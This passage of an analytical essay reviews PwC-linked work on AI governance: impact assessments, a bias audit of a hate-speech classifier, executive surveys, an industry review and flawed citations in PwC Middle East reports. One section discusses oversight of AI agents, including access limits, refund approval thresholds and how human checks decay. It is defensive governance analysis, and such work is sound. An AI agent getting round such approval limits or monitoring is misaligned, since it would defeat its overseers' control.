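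Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability requires someone who can examine the assessment and demand changes. A company that judges its own assessment may end up setting its own standards, though they consider self-study better than none. Golbin Blumenfeld's independent reviewers help only if they can examine the assessment and demand changes. She says an assessment may include outside representatives, but does not give them a veto. She also does not call for publication or a way for people to seek redress. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) lists both among the components of an effective process.

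Selbst explains why a company might understate harm without anyone intending to deceive. Managers tend to recast public duties in terms of profit and liability, and give most attention to the parts that fit those terms. Golbin Blumenfeld's article is open to this criticism because she suggests that firms consider the "societal and reputational implications" of not assessing a system, and ask how to be thorough without overburdening themselves. The retailer might then give little weight to one false accusation a day because newspapers are unlikely to report it.

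Companies can also adopt safeguards for business reasons, and Selbst cites research suggesting that they took privacy more seriously once they treated it as a business risk. He expects assessments to be useful even when companies comply only partly, because regulators can learn from the documents how firms make these decisions. To counter self-interest, he proposes that the law set minimum standards and specify which harms count. He is wary of relying on paid outside assessors because they depend on the industry for business. That caution applies to PwC, which sells such assessments.

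### When an AI agent changes after approval

AI agents make it harder to know what a firm has approved, because they choose their own steps and may act in ways that nobody saw in testing. In PwC's *Unlocking value with AI agents* (2025), Golbin Blumenfeld, Kosar and Sen advise firms to govern agents within their wider AI programme and to raise an agent's tier according to its autonomy and the possible effects of its decisions. They also recommend giving each agent only the access it needs, logging its access to sensitive data, monitoring it continuously and planning for its retirement.

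Their example is an agent that helps airline customers. It might enter a passenger's details in an outside search engine, so they suggest that an agent that searches the web should have no access to customer data. They also suggest that a person approve any refund above $200. This limits the size of each refund the agent can issue alone, but it could still issue 50 mistaken refunds of $190, worth $9,500, without approval. The airline would also need a limit on the daily total.

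Human approval can also become a formality. The three authors warn that staff under pressure may start to skip even easy checks, and recommend comparing the agent's decisions with human decisions. The airline could mix in some refund requests that should be rejected, to test whether staff are still reading them.

With these measures, a firm approves a set of permissions and keeps monitoring how the agent uses them, which suits agents better than a single sign-off. But the paper does not specify which changes should trigger a new approval. A vendor might replace the underlying model overnight, or an employee might connect the agent to the payroll system. Either change should prompt at least a new tiering decision, and the payroll connection should wait until that decision is made.

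### Tiers set by law

According to Business Age's *Governing AI agents*, the EU AI Act also sorts systems by risk, with duties that depend on a system's intended use and the danger it poses to individuals. Under Golbin Blumenfeld's approach, a firm writes its own criteria, which can include risks that matter mainly to the firm, such as bad publicity, but it cannot choose its systems' legal tier this way.

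A firm's risk tiers and the Act can classify the same technology differently. A firm that puts all facial recognition in its top tier would include a door lock that checks whether an employee's face matches the photograph on file. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers remote biometric identification, such as the retailer's search for banned shoppers, but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. The list also covers software that filters job applications, so the borrowed invoice tool would probably count as high-risk.

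Even under legal tiers, the company that supplies a system checks its own compliance for most uses on the list. This is still a first-party assessment, one carried out by the organisation that built the system, but a regulator can demand the documents and impose penalties.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A retailer in the EU must already comply with data protection law before it uses facial recognition on shoppers, but until the high-risk duties begin, whether the project gets a wider review depends largely on the retailer's own tiers.

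## What one tested system and studies of firms show

Golbin Blumenfeld wants independent reviewers to check AI systems, but she says little in her articles about what they should measure. A technical paper she wrote with five PwC colleagues in 2021 is more specific. In it, Singh and colleagues assessed a program that labelled tweets as hateful or harmless. The program, a neural network small enough to train on a laptop, is now dated, but the paper still shows how much a reviewer has to decide after a principle has been turned into a number.

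### From a checklist to measurements

The assessors started from the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, which an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2020. Singh and colleagues call the list "underspecified" because, for example, it includes checks for unfair bias but not a method for calculating it. They chose measurements for three of the list's seven requirements.

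| What they assessed | Requirement | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Technical robustness and safety | Share of 3,803 unseen tweets that the model labelled correctly | 88% |
| Data bias | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | How often words for a group appear in hateful and harmless training tweets | "Gay" was about three times as common in hateful tweets |
| Embedding bias | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Whether 501 neutral words are more closely associated with one group than another | Larger gaps for religion than for gender |
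| Classification bias | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Whether the model's scores depend on the group a comment mentions | Differences by gender and religion |
| Interpretability | Transparency | Which words raise or lower the model's scores | Strong language had the most influence |

The 88% score is less impressive than it looks because about two-thirds of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that called every tweet hateful would have scored 66%. The model also wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless tweets. As with the face search, false alerts would far outnumber correct ones where the target is rare. If one comment in 100 were hateful, about nine flags in ten would be wrong.

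The assessors used the next two measurements to look for possible causes of unfairness. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, and words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. For each neutral word, such as "admirable" or "miserable", the assessors compared its average similarity to women's words ("she", "aunt") with its average similarity to men's words ("he", "uncle"). They then averaged the gaps over all 501 words.

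The training data contained little evidence about religion. Only about 40 of the 34,220 training tweets referred to Islam, and about 40 referred to Christianity. Singh and colleagues report that Islam appeared in a larger share of hateful tweets than Christianity did (0.10% against 0.07%), but the difference amounts to only a few tweets.

### What "favour" means

Classification bias is the measurement closest to what happens to users. The assessors first had to find the comments that mentioned each group, using word lists and a tool that recognises the names of religious and national groups. The groups a comment mentions may have little to do with whom it attacks. In one of their examples, the software labelled a comment about Hitler as referring to both men and Islam, because the writer called him "he" and mentioned Muslims.

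The model gave each comment a probability of being hateful. Hateful comments that mentioned women scored 85.6% on average, against 80.4% for those that mentioned men. Among harmless comments, the averages were 14.0% for women and 15.4% for men. The model was slightly better at distinguishing hateful from harmless comments when they mentioned women. But the comments about women were not the same as those about men, and the abuse of women in the data may have been cruder and easier to recognise.

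To deal with this, the assessors swapped the gender terms and scored each comment again. One tweet called a man a fool, and its score rose from 0.9811 to 0.9891 when "guy" became "gal". Singh and colleagues count this as favouring women. In their usage, the model favours a group when it gives a higher score to hateful comments about that group or a lower score to harmless ones, because those scores are closer to the right answer. The model favoured women in 55.9% of comments and men in 43.4%. In the remaining 0.7%, the two scores were the same to four decimal places.

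These percentages are based on the number of comments affected, regardless of the size of each change. The tweet about the fool would almost certainly be flagged in either version, yet it counts as much as a comment that the swap moves from acceptable to banned.

### A formula that can cancel out a bias

The assessors also wrote template sentences and filled in different groups. One harmless template was "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". They summarised the results with a counterfactual bias formula:

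CB = sum of (score for the reference group − average score for the other groups) × g

For each sentence about the reference group, the assessors take its score and subtract the average score of the same sentence about other groups. They multiply the difference by the sign g, which is +1 for a hateful sentence and −1 for a harmless one, because a higher score is correct for a hateful sentence and a mistake for a harmless one. They then add up the results, and a positive total means that the model favours the reference group.

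A mistake on one kind of sentence can offset an advantage on the other. The following invented example has two sentences, and A is the reference group.

| Sentence | Score for group A | Score for group B | Difference | After applying g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Hateful | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

If the platform removes everything that scores above 0.50, it removes the harmless sentence about group A and leaves the one about group B, even though the total suggests that the model treats the groups alike. It removes both hateful sentences, so the higher score doesn't benefit group A.

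Something close to this happened in the paper. Harmless template sentences about Islam scored 15.6% on average, against 11.2% for Christianity, and hateful ones scored 67.9% against 63.5%. Both gaps are 4.4 percentage points, but the formula returned just −0.0067, which Singh and colleagues read as slightly favouring Christianity. They noticed from the averages that the model seemed to treat all talk of Islam as more hateful, but a manager who saw only the formula's result would have missed this. Reporting scores for harmless and hateful sentences separately would solve the problem.

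For gender, the formula returned 0.0737 with men as the reference group, meaning that the model favoured men in the template sentences. The test with swapped comments had shown the opposite bias. An assessor who ran only one of these tests could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on the test. The formula's two results are hard to compare because it adds up differences without dividing by the number of sentences, so doubling the number of templates would roughly double the total.

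### What the assessment left undecided

To interpret the model's predictions, the assessors used two standard tools: LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a single prediction, and SHAP, which does something similar across a whole dataset. In one tweet, "filthy" and "sick" pushed the score towards hateful, while "vote" and "liberals" pushed it the other way. Profanity had a large influence across the hateful comments. A model that relies on swearing may miss politely worded contempt and flag friends who swear at each other, so both errors are worth testing for.

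Singh and colleagues call their work a first-party assessment, meaning that the assessors belonged to the organisation but had no part in developing the model and no stake in the result. A separate team had built the model, but both teams worked for PwC, and the assessors used PwC's own toolkit for part of the bias testing. The model was also only a proof of concept, so the paper does not show what happens when a bad result threatens a launch.

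The paper reports a 4.4-point gap between religions but sets no threshold for acceptable bias. Its results could inform a decision on whether to put the model into use, but someone at the firm would still have to decide how much bias was too much. The paper leaves the reduction of risks as a next step. It does not test resistance to cyberattack, or privacy, which the assessors set aside because the data was public. It also does not measure human oversight or accountability, which matter most to Golbin Blumenfeld's argument about governance. The assessors write that the context has to determine which metrics to use, which matches her case for contextualisation.

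### What executives tell PwC

PwC mostly asks executives how firms in general are doing. For its 2025 survey, 310 US leaders at director level or above answered between September 26 and October 2. Half of them chose difficulty in turning principles into scaled, operational processes as a top barrier, making it the most common choice. Each could pick up to three barriers, so it was not necessarily the biggest problem for each person who picked it.

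In May 2026, PwC published a similar survey of Irish business leaders, in which 77% chose the same barrier. PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI practices are still in their infancy in Ireland* (2026) compares the two countries.

| Answer | US, 2025 | Ireland, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty turning principles into operational processes | 50% | 77% |
| Unclear ownership | 20% | 37% |
| Lack of tools | 37% | 30% |
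| Not enough resources for responsible AI | 29% | 65% |
| "Very effective" at responsible AI, average across several areas | 49% | 23% |
| Human oversight as a safeguard for AI agents | 52% | 72% |
| Evaluation and testing as a safeguard for AI agents | 52% | 37% |

PwC Ireland concludes that Irish firms trail American ones, but the executives were rating their own organisations, and the Irish executives may just be harsher judges. They have the EU AI Act to think about, and only 14% said they were fully prepared for it. PwC does not give the size of the Irish sample. The surveys support Golbin Blumenfeld's view that firms find it hard to put principles into practice, at least as executives see it, although the respondents were choosing from a list of barriers that PwC had written.

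PwC's claim about money is weaker. The firm reports that 58% of the US executives say responsible AI improves return on investment and efficiency, and adds that organisations investing in it "are realizing measurable returns". But PwC asked about the biggest benefits that organisations "can gain", so an executive could choose that answer without having measured anything. In PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI* (2025), Jennifer Kosar, one of Golbin Blumenfeld's co-authors, more carefully reports that the 58% say such work "can enhance" returns, though she also says that executives are already seeing results.

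Surveys tend to get less positive answers when they ask about actual results. PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries that same autumn, according to PwC Ireland (2026). The Irish Times' *Irish and global firms struggling to profit from artificial intelligence, says PwC* (2026) reports that only 29% said AI had increased their revenue in the past year. That question was about AI in general, so the answers do not contradict the 58%, but they show why expected benefits should not be read as measured ones.

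Even accurate reports of success would not show that governance caused it. PwC Ireland cites another PwC study, in which the firms leading in AI were 1.7 times as likely to have a responsible AI framework. Governance may have helped these firms, but they may also have had money for a governance team because their AI was already profitable, or have managed both AI and governance well. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to track firms' returns and failures before and after they introduced governance, and compare them with those of similar firms that had not. A one-off survey cannot do this, and PwC has an interest in a favourable result because it sells advice on AI governance.

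Golbin Blumenfeld herself has doubted such figures. In April 2024, PwC surveyed 1,001 US executives, and 58% said they had made a preliminary assessment of their AI risks. About one in ten claimed to have fully implemented the 11 capabilities that PwC considers key. She told Tech Brew, in *Companies are lagging on responsible AI safeguards, PwC report finds*, that the numbers "don't always match our experiences" with organisations. She said some firms assume they have a responsible AI programme because they have cybersecurity, privacy or older risk management functions. Her own evidence comes from firms that work with PwC, and those firms may not be typical either.

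She also thought the results showed a need for better ways to measure the value of this work. The most common reason executives gave for not investing more, chosen by 29%, was that it was hard to quantify how much risk the work removed.

### What researchers find inside firms

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an independent review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (August 2026), covers 161 empirical studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 100 of the studies found that tools, policies and guidelines were too abstract to apply to real development work. This evidence, which comes mostly from academics rather than consultants, is good support for Golbin Blumenfeld's argument that general principles leave teams without instructions.

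The review also found that, in more than 120 of the studies, firms gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described teams with too few staff and too little time to do more than surface-level checks for bias. Better instructions would not solve this problem, because a firm can carefully define fairness for its context and appoint an owner and a reviewer, but still give the reviewer too little time. Golbin Blumenfeld's framework assigns the duties, but the firm's leaders still have to fund that work and accept the delays.

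Lack of expertise is just as common in the review. Some practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. Others removed sex from the data and assumed this dealt with bias, though a model can often infer sex from other details. Data scientists also trusted the charts from interpretability tools too much. These findings support her 2021 warning about vendors' tools. They also apply to assessments like the one of the hate speech model, whose formula could easily reassure someone who did not know how it worked.

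Deng and colleagues report progress too. Before 2023, studies often described a few motivated employees improvising fairness tests, sometimes after a public scandal. More recent studies describe regular testing procedures, specialist jobs and, in some firms, documentation that counts towards staff performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

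Practitioners often win support for this work by pointing to regulation, including laws that have not yet taken effect. Customer demand also helps, as Golbin Blumenfeld suggested when she said that consumers were pushing companies to do better. But Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a firm sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing its decisions. They cite research showing that this happened with anti-discrimination law and later with privacy. The three lines of defence and impact assessments could also become symbolic, since both produce documents that a firm can show to a regulator even if no one acted on them.

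The review has limits. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and a sixth, Selbst, has made criticisms of impact assessments that are similar to some of the review's conclusions. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning and Western firms. The review counts papers that mention a problem, which doesn't measure the share of firms that have it. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know much more about what gets in the way of governance than about how far it reduces harm.

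### Fabricated citations at PwC Middle East

In one case, practice in PwC's own network fell short of policy. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, including one that promoted AI agents to executives. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, so it too stood to gain from the story. Constantin (2026) reports in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings.

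Only four citations met GPTZero's strict definition of a fabrication. One cited a paper on air quality in Riyadh that does not appear in the named journal. Many other citations pointed to real pages that did not support the claims. A report on electric vehicles said China had 13 million public charging points, but the source gave 3.58 million. Another report said four governments were using a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse, but GPTZero found no evidence of this in the cited sources. One web address still contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT.

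PwC Middle East said it took the accuracy of its research seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", International Accounting Bulletin reports. Updating the citations would not correct any false claims in the research itself.

In its network-wide AI policy, PwC promises human review throughout the use of AI and testing for accuracy. It also says that implementation is continuing and that member firms adapt the policy to local conditions. The policy page is undated, so the earliest of the four reports may predate the policy. By December 2025, though, the firm had a framework setting out when human review was required, according to its head of human resources in HR Grapevine's *PwC's HR chief urges staff to question AI outputs during decision-making* (2025).

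Nothing in GPTZero's investigation or the press coverage connects Golbin Blumenfeld, who works for PwC's US firm, with the four reports. The reports are a poor guide to how often PwC makes such mistakes, because GPTZero was looking for suspicious documents. PwC Middle East published the mistakes whatever their cause, but The Decoder questions whether AI is to blame, and GPTZero found many ordinary human errors, including a repeated paragraph and a missing reference.

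The case fits her argument that a principle needs a specific rule and a responsible person. "Human review" could mean a quick read for style. A rule that a named editor must open every cited page and confirm the claim would probably have caught most of these errors, and would have taken a few hours per report. But a company that tiers its AI uses by risk might not have written that rule, because a marketing paper seems harmless compared with a loan model or a face search. GPTZero found three popular AI chatbots repeating false claims from one of the reports, so the errors had spread beyond the people who read it.
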